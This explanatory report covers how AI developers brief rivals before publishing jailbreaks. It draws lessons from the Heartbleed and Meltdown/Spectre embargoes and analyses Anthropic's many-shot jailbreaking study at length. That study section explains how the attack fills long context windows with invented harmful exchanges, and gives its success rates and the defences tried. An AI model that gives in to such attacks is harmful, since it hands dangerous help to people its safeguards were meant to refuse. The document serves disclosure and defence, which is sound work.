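# Briefing rival AI developers before publishing an attack on their models

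## What it means to brief rival developers before publishing an attack

A cross-developer briefing gives other affected AI developers private notice of an attack before it is published. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic published an attack that worked on its own Claude models and on other companies' models, and disclosed that it had already briefed other AI developers privately. The idea comes from software security, where vendors have handled shared flaws this way for decades, but it only partly fits AI models.

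The attack was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon, for example. Many also add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Some jailbreaks work only for a narrow set of questions, but a universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, and testers keep finding them. The UK government's AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find such attacks themselves, reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that universal jailbreaks were still being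 found in the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why one attack works on many companies' models

A cross-model attack works, with little or no change, on models from several developers because those models have a lot in common. Developers train on much the same text, largely from the web. They teach refusal by similar methods, showing the model examples of good answers and then rewarding the answers that people or other models rate higher. The finished models also share abilities, such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability, which developers can't simply remove because their customers pay for it. Anthropic found that extra examples strengthened the attack along the same kind of curve as they improved performance on harmless tasks.

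Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested how much the similarity between two models affects whether a jailbreak for one works on the other. They ran 10,329 known jailbreak inputs on each of 20 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, and sampled ten answers to each input. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary, harmless text, by checking whether the two models place the same prompts close together internally. The stronger a jailbreak was on one model, and the more similar the two models were, the more likely it was to work on the other. No pair of very similar models resisted each other's jailbreaks, though some fairly dissimilar pairs shared them too. The pattern was more consistent among the larger models.

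All 20 models came from three families, so the evidence on closed commercial models is indirect. It still suggests that a developer with a new attack on its own model should take the risk to its rivals seriously and check whether the attack works on their models, because attacks don't transfer consistently.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed schedule. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988, describes the usual sequence in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, then develops and tests a fix. Meanwhile, both sides keep the flaw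 secret for an agreed period called the embargo. Then the vendor, the researcher or both publish, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. The time between private notice and publication is called the fix window.

Users install the fix for a software flaw only after the flaw is published, so publication starts a race between users who haven't yet installed the fix and attackers who have just read about the flaw. A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this race by changing the system for every user at once and publishing afterwards. This isn't possible with open-weight models, because nobody can update the copies already downloaded.

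In 2023, a Google team found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data. The team privately told OpenAI, a direct competitor of Google, and went public only after the standard 90 days had passed (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

Agreeing on a publication date gets harder with more than two parties, and how much harder depends on where the flaw is. Often many products contain the same faulty component, so one vendor writes the fix and the others adopt it. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal supply chain, several products have the same flaw independently, usually because they share a design, and every vendor has to write its own fix. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare in software and very hard to coordinate. One from 2002, involving a protocol for managing network equipment, remains among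 the most complex it has handled.

A cross-model attack is a horizontal case because no developer has a patch that the others can install. Anthropic can send OpenAI a description of the attack, and perhaps examples to train against, but OpenAI has to develop its own fix. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

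The companies will not finish their fixes at the same time. If one developer is ready and another needs a further month, waiting leaves the first company's users exposed for longer, while publishing exposes the second company's users. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* says there is no single right answer, and recommends keeping everyone talking and planning for an early leak. Even announcing a fix can do damage. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, warns vendors in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that a published fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products.

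Each extra party makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives an example in which each party has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking. Ten parties would then have about a 99% chance of keeping the secret, but a thousand would have only a 37% chance. By that arithmetic, the risk should be low for a briefing among AI developers, since only a handful of companies train the leading models. But each company will have to tell many of its own staff, so the risk is higher than the number of companies suggests.

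### What can count as a fix

The quickest remedy is usually to update the safety classifier, which a developer can retrain without touching the main model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a classifier one example of each of six types of jailbreak, had another model write many imitations, and retrained the classifier on them all. The attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets the harmful answer, fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the classifier had never seen. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. This is a strong result for so little data, but the researchers had fixed the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep altering the attack until something worked.

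Updating a classifier can take days, but making it hold up against a determined tester takes longer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a campaign in which the UK institute attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and more than a dozen detailed reports led OpenAI to change its product, its policy enforcement and how it trained its classifiers. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two security vulnerabilities that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its ChatGPT Agent product that summer.

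A developer can sometimes change the programming interface through which other companies' software uses the model, for example by returning less information with each answer or refusing certain kinds of request. Cattell and colleagues describe an early case where the remedy involved limiting what the interface revealed. It was the first entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. Such a change can go live within days if the developer controls the servers. It helps only when the attack depends on the feature being restricted, and honest customers lose that feature too.

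Retraining the main model is slower, taking at least weeks and more often months once testing is included, and it may not stop the attack. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse many-shot jailbreaks, the attack still succeeded but needed more examples. Screening and modifying the prompt worked better, in one case cutting the success rate from 61% to 2%. Some remedies have to wait for a redesign or the next release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to rebuild its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A new release can also bring back an old problem, so Cattell and colleagues recommend storing the evidence for every accepted report and rerunning it on later versions.

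These remedies are harder to verify than an ordinary software patch. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code removes the flaw and can usually demonstrate that it is gone. A jailbreak exploits a tendency spread across billions of parameters, and a developer can measure how often that tendency shows but can't prove that it has been eliminated. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, which describes a 2023 attack, distinguishes between patching an exploit, one particular way of using a weakness, and patching the vulnerability, the weakness itself. OpenAI stopped the exploit. The vulnerability was that language models memorise training data and can diverge from their trained behaviour. SecurityWeek quoted the research team as saying that this is "much harder to understand and to patch".

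### Why tell a competitor, and why not

The main reason to brief rivals is that a successful attack on one company's model can harm people outside that company. Someone looking for help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will answer. If a developer protects its own model and then publishes, it gives that person a method to use on everyone else's. Keeping quiet is also risky, because someone else may find the same attack independently. Anthropic gave this as a reason to publish many-shot jailbreaking, an attack it thought others were likely to find because it was so simple.

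Over time, self-interest also favors briefing rivals, because the company that has an attack today may need a warning next year. CERT/CC compares disclosure to a repeated game, in which players who would cheat each other once learn to cooperate because they will meet again. A vendor that keeps publishing early tends to be left out of the next case, and CERT/CC reminds impatient vendors of this. It is less certain that the same incentive works among AI developers, because they have far fewer shared cases behind them and may value a few months' lead in the market more than a good reputation among security staff.

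The most obvious reason not to brief rivals is competition. A briefing gives a rival free research and spares it some public trouble, and FIRST lists deliberate withholding for competitive advantage among the causes of failed coordination between vendors. Developers also like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers. Admitting to a universal jailbreak therefore damages their reputation, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and a briefing makes that admission to the rivals best placed to use it against them.

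Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think that fear of liability keeps companies quiet. They cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's written record of its model's risks might help someone suing it prove negligence. Their argument concerns reports from outsiders, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to briefings, for both the sender and the recipient. The sender has put in writing that its own model was vulnerable. The recipient can no longer say that it didn't know, and if its fix is late or poor, a competitor has dated proof that it was told.

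Briefing rivals also raises an antitrust concern, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on matters such as prices, output and the timing of products. Sharing the technical details of an attack is very different from making such an agreement. But an embargo is an agreement among competitors about timing, and the companies' lawyers will want to be consulted if the discussion turns to holding back a model or feature until everyone is ready. This is more a reason to keep briefings narrow than to avoid them.

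### Which flaws suit an embargo

Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Conventional security holes generally qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with how a model acts are behavioural flaws, such as deception, manipulation or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

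Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the developer works on a fix in good faith. If the flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce says it "may" inform them too, but doesn't commit to doing so. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to give notice, based on whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep people from choosing a safer product.

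An embargo leaves users relying on a product without knowing what is wrong with it. It makes sense only if the developer uses the time to reduce the danger and if publishing sooner would have helped attackers more than users.

Many companies treat jailbreaks as a problem of model behaviour rather than a security vulnerability. OpenAI's (2025) policy for numbering security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and sends reports of them to separate channels. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in only 27% of cases, against 90% for model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers. A developer that wants to warn its competitors may therefore find no official channel and have to rely on knowing someone there.

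Cattell and colleagues would drop the security test. Their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, including sycophancy and bias, which the security definition misses. Each developer would publish an extended model card describing the model's purpose and known limits, and would widen it as new uses became common. Software would automatically check that a reported flaw is real, and an independent panel would hear appeals when a developer rejected a report. The proposal suits cross-model attacks less well, because five companies that receive the same jailbreak could judge it by five different standards. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can be a reportable flaw in one model and not in another whose maker promised less.

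These differences reflect a dispute over whether anyone can fix a jailbreak in time. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support their view of what a first response can do, but Google's description fits the underlying weakness, which no classifier update removes. Even without a complete fix, an embargo can be worthwhile if developers can do something useful before publication, as they usually can for a universal jailbreak. If the problem is that a model flatters its users, there may be no such quick step, and a two-month embargo would leave those users unwarned.

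## How software embargoes broke: Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

Software companies have kept shared flaws secret while they fixed them for far longer than AI developers have, and two of their best-documented embargoes ended early. Heartbleed, in April 2014, was a bug in one widely used piece of free software. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, were flaws in the design of the processors inside most computers and phones. Between them, the two cases show four ways an embargo can fail:

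- Some affected parties get notice much later than others, or never.
- Work on the fix gives the flaw away.
- Some of those affected cannot patch.
- The fix window is too long for the secret to last, or too short for the slowest vendor to finish.

### Heartbleed, April 2014

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which could hold passwords or encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

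Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed in March 2014. Google patched its own servers on 21 March but did not tell OpenSSL's core team until 1 April. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told reporters that Google said it had already "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo" by then, according to the Illawarra Mercury, an Australian newspaper. Cox didn't have their names, and Google declined to give them.

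CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, patched on 31 March, the day before OpenSSL heard about the bug. Akamai, a similar company, patched on 4 April, and Facebook also knew early. Nobody has fully explained how CloudFlare found out. In the post *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Seifried (2014), a member of Red Hat's security team, thought CloudFlare was crediting Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, or Finland's national cyber security centre. The dates rule that out, because Codenomicon found the bug only on 2 April. Eronen (2014), replying for the Finnish centre in the same thread, wrote that Codenomicon had told only the centre, which had told only OpenSSL. A tip from someone at Google looks more likely, and people close to Silicon Valley's security teams told the newspaper the same.

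Codenomicon's discovery ended the embargo. OpenSSL had brought in Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, late on 6 April. Red Hat then wrote to a private mailing list for Linux distributors, the groups that package the system for users. It left out the technical details but offered them on request, and gave 9 April as the publication date. On 7 April the Finnish centre passed Codenomicon's report to OpenSSL, which published a couple of hours later. Seifried understood the reasoning to be that two groups had found the same bug and could reproduce it, so criminals probably could too, and two more days of secrecy would protect nobody.

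Red Hat, SuSE, Debian and a few other distributors therefore had less than a day's notice. Durumeric and colleagues found that Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none, and the newspaper's list of those not told in advance also included Amazon Web Services, Twitter and Yahoo. A scan 22 hours after publication found that 630 of the 10,000 most popular sites, including Yahoo, were still vulnerable. By then, likely attackers had also begun scanning.

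Eronen told the newspaper that OpenSSL should have kept the secret for longer, because many websites would then have patched before the public knew. Traffic records support this view. Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks in traffic from four sites before publication, and attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards. But four sites are a small sample, and OpenSSL had no such records when it made the decision.

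Google's conduct divided opinion. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called the company "very selfish". The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it "perfectly reasonable" for Google to fix its own servers first, and doubted that 11 days mattered much for a bug that had existed for two years. Gray has a point about Google's own servers, but warning selected infrastructure companies before OpenSSL is harder to defend, because only OpenSSL could issue the official fix that everyone else would install.

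### Meltdown and Spectre, June 2017 to January 2018

To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and starts them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work, but traces remain in its fast short-term memory, and a hostile program can use them to infer data it should never see. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) describes tests in which an attack running on one virtual machine could read the memory of another on the same physical computer. This was a serious problem for cloud companies, because their customers share physical computers.

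Horn, of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Other researchers found them independently. Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, so the deadline would have been 30 August. Intel (2018), replying to questions from a committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Project Zero had consulted the companies and extended the deadline to 9 January 2018, 222 days after Horn's report.

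Companies learned of the flaws at different times during those months. ARM told some of its customers within ten days, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), which covers a panel of the people involved, reports that Google's own incident response team heard only in mid-July because the chipmakers assumed that Horn had already told the right colleagues. It also reports that nobody included web browsers in the work until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could run through one, and that Red Hat got official notice at the end of November, about five weeks before the flaws became public.

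For months the chipmakers shared little with each other. The panellists said this changed at a meeting in early November between chipmakers, researchers and a few other vendors. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, particularly credited a Google engineer who walked Microsoft and others through a fix Google had devised. "Who shares mitigations with competitors?" Doerr asked. Rivals can evidently share fixes as well as warnings, but here it took them five months.

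It is also unclear who was in charge of the embargo. The companies told Congress that Project Zero had set the date after consulting them. Matt Linton of Google said on the panel that the chipmakers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to tell. If both accounts are right, Project Zero set the deadline while the chipmakers chose whom to tell, so nobody had to check that everyone who was told had enough time.

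### How the fix gave the flaw away

Linux developers review each other's changes in public, so they could not prepare this fix in secret. At the end of October they published patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. The patches separated the kernel's map of memory from the one that ordinary programs use. Corbet (2017), in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, wrote that they were meant to address processor bugs that could reveal how the kernel's memory was laid out. The flaw under embargo was much more serious because it let attackers read what the memory contained.

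The work looked odd to people who follow Linux closely. Willison (2018) quoted one observer who thought it resembled "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Then, on 26 December, an AMD developer asked for the new protection to be off by default on AMD's chips. The protection slowed machines down, so AMD had an ordinary commercial reason to want an exemption. But to justify the request, Lendacky (2017) wrote in *x86/cpu, x86/pti* that AMD's processors do not let a less privileged program reach more privileged data, even when guessing ahead. A careful reader could now work out which processor feature was at fault and what an attacker would gain from it.

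Outsiders soon worked out roughly what was being kept secret. One of them, Puranik, told All About Circuits about noticing the patches and expecting one bug rather than two. Google published on 3 January, six days before the agreed date, citing press reports and growing speculation that made an attack more likely.

The patch was public, and so was an engineer's explanation of why one company didn't need it, so the embargo could break without anyone on the list breaking a promise. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018), a vulnerability analyst at CERT/CC, told the Senate that information had started to appear in public in November. Manion thought a case this big had been unlikely to survive a long embargo.

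### Who heard late, or not at all

On 24 January the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked why they had imposed an embargo and whether they had warned CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. None of them had warned either, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Both bodies learned of the flaws when the public did. CyberScoop reported that the committee also questioned embargoes on security flaws "in general".

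Smaller companies fared badly too. SecurityWeek reported that the news caught the cloud company DigitalOcean off guard, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been able to prepare their cloud services. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat said on the panel that it had taken a lot of pressure to bring in other commercial Linux companies, which then helped write the fixes. The narrow list therefore delayed some of the people who could have sped up the work.

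Some vendors may have been left out deliberately. Manion explained that coordinators sometimes don't notify a vendor whose disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo, and thought this might have played a part. The example in the testimony was KRACK, a 2017 Wi-Fi security flaw that the OpenBSD operating system patched before the agreed date. Leaving such a vendor out protects the secret but harms the vendor's users, who had no say in the policy.

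The most political complaint came from the Senate Commerce Committee (2018), which wrote to companies in February that "a handful of Chinese customers", but not the US government, had been among those first told of the flaws. The committee asked whether a foreign government or criminals could have used the flaws in the meantime. It cited a press report for the early notice and gave no evidence that anyone had exploited that notice. Intel told the House that it had seen no sign of an attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because the senators still had to ask companies whether they could detect one.

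Intel explained that it sells components rather than finished computers, so it needs its customers' help to get fixes to users. By that reasoning, Intel would give early notice to a large foreign customer but not to a government agency that can't write a patch. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws were published early, before it had done so. Manion told senators that the delay in informing the Department of Homeland Security was "probably too long".

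Choosing which governments to tell is awkward for a company with customers everywhere, as Manion acknowledged, because governments are both buyers and regulators. A few days' notice might not have helped much. A Microsoft programme warns qualified governments five days before publication, but Meltdown and Spectre became public six days before the planned date, so a warning on that schedule would have come too late.

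### Those who could not patch, and those who ran out of time

Some machines remained vulnerable after the Heartbleed fix was published. Durumeric and colleagues found the bug in more than 70 models of built-in devices and software packages. The most popular sites patched quickly, but overall patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months after publication. When the researchers contacted the operators responsible for the remaining servers, patching rose by 47%. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they didn't directly control the machines or had missed them in their own checks.

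Even diligent owners could not completely fix Meltdown and Spectre. Updates to operating systems and to the processors' built-in instructions reduced the danger from some variants, but Manion testified that most of the flaws could be fully fixed only with new chips. In factories and hospitals, a bad update can also stop equipment that has to keep running, so Manion advised operators of such systems not to install anything without significant testing.

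Intel argued that most industrial equipment was at low risk, and that warning the people who maintain it would not have produced fixes any sooner. That may be true, but early notice has uses besides writing fixes. The chairs of the two congressional committees made the opposite case in a letter to CERT/CC, saying that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively "can significantly increase the risks" (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

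Seven months was still not long enough for everyone. Intel's first updates made some machines unstable, and a Microsoft update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting. Worst of all, the first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed the problem's complexity and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. Puranik described developers who were still testing when the news broke because they thought they had until 9 January.

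Earlier notice to the companies that joined late would have helped more than a later publication date, which would not have solved this because the secret was already leaking in November. Paul Kocher, who co-discovered Spectre, said at a conference that April that "the embargo process for hardware bugs is something we don't know how to do" (SecureWorld, 2018).

### The vendors' defence

The companies defended their short list by arguing that every added party raises the risk of a leak. Intel told the House that informing more technology companies would probably not have sped up the fixes and would have made premature disclosure more likely. Doerr made the same argument on the panel, and was surprised that the secret had lasted six months with thousands of people working on it.

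People who watched Heartbleed unfold held similar views. Gray said that groups given advance notice "always leak like sieves", and would tell only individuals with a record of keeping quiet. eWeek reported that even DigitalOcean's representative, whose company had reason to want more notice, accepted that nobody could get the whole internet to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Neither embargo is known to have ended because someone on the notification list talked. The Heartbleed embargo ended after a second discovery of the bug, and public patches gave away Meltdown and Spectre. This doesn't refute the vendors' argument for short lists, because both lists were fairly short and a longer one might have leaked sooner. But the vendors gave Congress only a general principle, without a count of past leaks to support it.

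Manion offered a rough count of leaks. CERT/CC normally tells more vendors and other parties than the chipmakers did, yet over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of "a few leaks" by organisations it had notified and none by the US government's response teams. CERT/CC had an interest in the argument because it had been left out, and probably few of those cases were as tempting to leak as this one. The count is still better evidence than anything on the other side. Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall and said it had protected many users at once, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

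### Guidance and time limits

The companies had written advice available. In June 2017, the same month that Horn reported the flaws, FIRST's working group published guidelines for disclosure involving several vendors. CERT/CC published its own guide in August. Manion told the Senate that existing guidance allowed for telling governments sooner.

CERT/CC follows the supply chain when deciding whom to notify. It first tells those who can write the original fix, in this case the chipmakers, and then companies that build on their products, such as operating system makers. In rare cases, coordinators should also warn major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. If a vendor insists on a short embargo, coordinators can tell it shortly before publication instead of excluding it. Manion also recommended shorter embargoes for cases with more parties. This advice is uncomfortable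 because those cases usually take the longest to fix, but they are also the hardest to keep secret.

Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every such case, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators or an organisation independent of any one government. Manion considered disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem", but not disclosure among many vendors.

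The usual time limits vary. CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a fix, except in special circumstances. Project Zero keeps its 90-day limit, but since 2021 it has generally held back technical details for another 30 days when the vendor patches in time, so that users can install the update. In July 2025 it also began naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. This gives companies further down the supply chain an early sign that a patch is coming.

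Linux distributors work to much shorter limits. Their private list, the one Red Hat used for Heartbleed, normally allows embargoes of seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to draft kernel documentation on the oss-sec mailing list. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, quoted a complaint from Johannes Segitz of SUSE that the 14-day rule leads people to work around the list by telling selected parties in advance and bringing in the list only near the end. As a result, a rule meant to prevent leaks can lead to some parties getting earlier notice than others.

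All these limits date from when people found most flaws by hand. In May 2026 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) warned the White House's national cyber director that AI systems were finding software flaws on a scale that existing processes could not handle. More than 99% of the flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were still unpatched when the company announced the model that April. The members also asked whether competitors needed new legal protection, including from antitrust law, to share sensitive security information with each other.

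## Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024: the briefing and its limits

Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, after privately telling some of its competitors about it. Its paper documents the attack unusually well, with success rates, a formula for how the attack gains strength, and tests of several defences. The company has published only a few sentences about the briefing. The paper's measurements still help in judging the briefing, because they show what the companies that received it could have fixed.

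### How the attack works

A context window is the most text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 it was around 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a long essay. By the time Anthropic published the attack, some models could take in a million tokens, or several long novels. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills that extra room with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end.

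A safety-trained model will probably still refuse a harmful request after a handful of examples of an assistant answering similar ones, but after a few hundred it often answers, because it has learned in context that the assistant in this conversation answers such requests. The effect is limited to that conversation, so the model still refuses other users as usual.

Other researchers had described short versions of the attack in 2023. Anthropic's team studied versions with hundreds of examples. The basic attack requires the programming interface, because chat products such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented earlier exchanges. Developers selling direct access to models with long context windows therefore had the most reason to want a warning.

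### What Anthropic measured

The team ran most of its experiments on Claude 2.0, using three kinds of test. The first was a set of harmful requests that a model had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. The second was a set of yes/no questions that measure traits such as psychopathy. In the third, people asked innocent questions and the team counted how often the model replied with insults. Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, also judged whether each answer to the harmful requests was a refusal. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 answers that people had labelled.

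The attack success rates on Claude 2.0 for the four categories of harmful request were as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were easier to get. About eight examples produced them more than half the time, and 256 examples, the most the team tried, produced them more than 90% of the time. A separate group within the team then repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the most successful attack that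 HarmBench's makers had tried on Claude 2.0.

The evidence about other companies' models is narrower. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mistral 7B, and with about 128 examples all four gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. But these were yes/no questions, so the test didn't show whether the models would explain how to build a weapon. The rates in the table are for Claude 2.0 alone. The team left out Google's models because Google didn't supply the probabilities that the comparison needed.

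A rival reading these results would have learned that its model probably shared the weakness, but would have had to find out for itself how much dangerous help an attacker could get. That seems enough to justify a briefing. Anthropic also found signs that one long prompt could work across many subjects, which would make it a universal jailbreak.

### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works, because a rate of one in a million and a rate of one in ten thousand both look like zero in a normal-sized test. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, and took the negative of its logarithm. This negative log-likelihood is zero if the model is certain to give the answer, and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it fell with the number of examples, *n*, according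 to a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

C, which Anthropic calls the intercept, sets how high the curve starts. The exponent, α, sets how quickly additional examples bring the curve down. K is a floor that the curve approaches. When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line whose steepness depends on α.

The harmless tasks that followed the same kind of curve included trivia and common-sense questions. Anthropic's team also showed how such a curve could arise in a much simplified model. Suppose one part of the network averages what it has gathered from all *n* examples, and later parts use this average to choose an answer. The average differs from its long-run value by a random error whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Positive and negative errors cancel to a first approximation, so the remaining effect also shrinks as 1/*n*, a power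 law with an exponent of 1. The team didn't test whether real models work this way. If they do, the attack and ordinary learning from examples use the same mechanism, and a developer would struggle to remove one without damaging the other.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same result. Unlike most software bugs, this weakness might get worse when the vendor releases a better product, which makes it awkward to keep under embargo.

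### Why more training only delayed it

Ordinary safety training raised C and left α roughly unchanged. The team then trained models specifically against the attack, giving them many-shot prompts with up to ten examples and rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers. This also raised C but had little effect on α or K.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, K is 0, and the attack works once the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.5, which is roughly a 60% chance of the harmful answer. If C is 4, the attacker needs 64 examples, because 4 divided by the square root of 64 is 0.5. If training doubles C to 8, the attacker needs 256. The training makes the attack four times as long, but anyone with a big enough context window can still carry it out.

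The delay is also shorter for a model that learns faster from examples. With α at 1 and everything else unchanged, the attacker would need 8 examples before the training and only 16 after it. To stop the attack permanently, a developer would have to bring α close to zero, so that extra examples add nothing, or raise K above 0.5, so that no number of examples is enough. Anthropic's team named these as the two routes to an effective fix, but none of its training methods achieved either.

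A delay can still be useful. If the developer in the invented case allowed only enough text for 200 examples, doubling C would block the attack completely, and Anthropic accepted that raising the intercept might be enough for models with a fixed limit. It doubted that this would last, because customers want long context windows and because combining many-shot jailbreaking with some other known jailbreaks brings the intercept back down, so a shorter prompt works. A company that retrained its model in response to the briefing would have done a lot of work without knowing how much time it would gain.

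### The warning that cut success from 61% to 2%

Changing the prompt before the model saw it worked much better than training. Anthropic's post describes classifying and modifying prompts, but the paper shows that modification alone cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The team put a short text before and after the user's prompt, warning the model that someone might be trying to trick it. A competing defence, which put 20 examples of refusals in front of the prompt, only reduced the rate to 54%.

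Anthropic's paper is inconsistent about which requests the test covered. The main text lists only deception, while an appendix lists all four categories together. The appendix is probably right, because the table's undefended rates for 205 examples average 59% across all four, and the rate for deception alone was 73%.

For a briefing, this was the most useful finding in the paper. A warning text needs no retraining, so any company told about it could have tried it on its own models the same day. For a cross-model attack, that is about as close as a defense comes to a patch that one developer can give another. But the team had barely tested it. They tried it on Claude 2.0 and not on rivals' models, didn't use prompts adapted to get round the warning, and left for later whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary work.

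### What Anthropic told its rivals

Near the top of the post, Anthropic wrote, "We briefed other AI developers about this vulnerability in advance". Further down, it said it had confidentially shared the details with many researchers, "both in academia and at competing AI companies", and that it wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share such exploits openly.

The first version of the paper, released that April, discusses the ethics of publishing but does not mention a briefing. The version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held in December, describes one briefly. Anthropic wrote that when it discovered how well the attack worked, it held "a responsible disclosure meeting" with many providers of large language models and went through its findings, including those on defences. A checklist at the end of the paper describes the providers as some of the largest.

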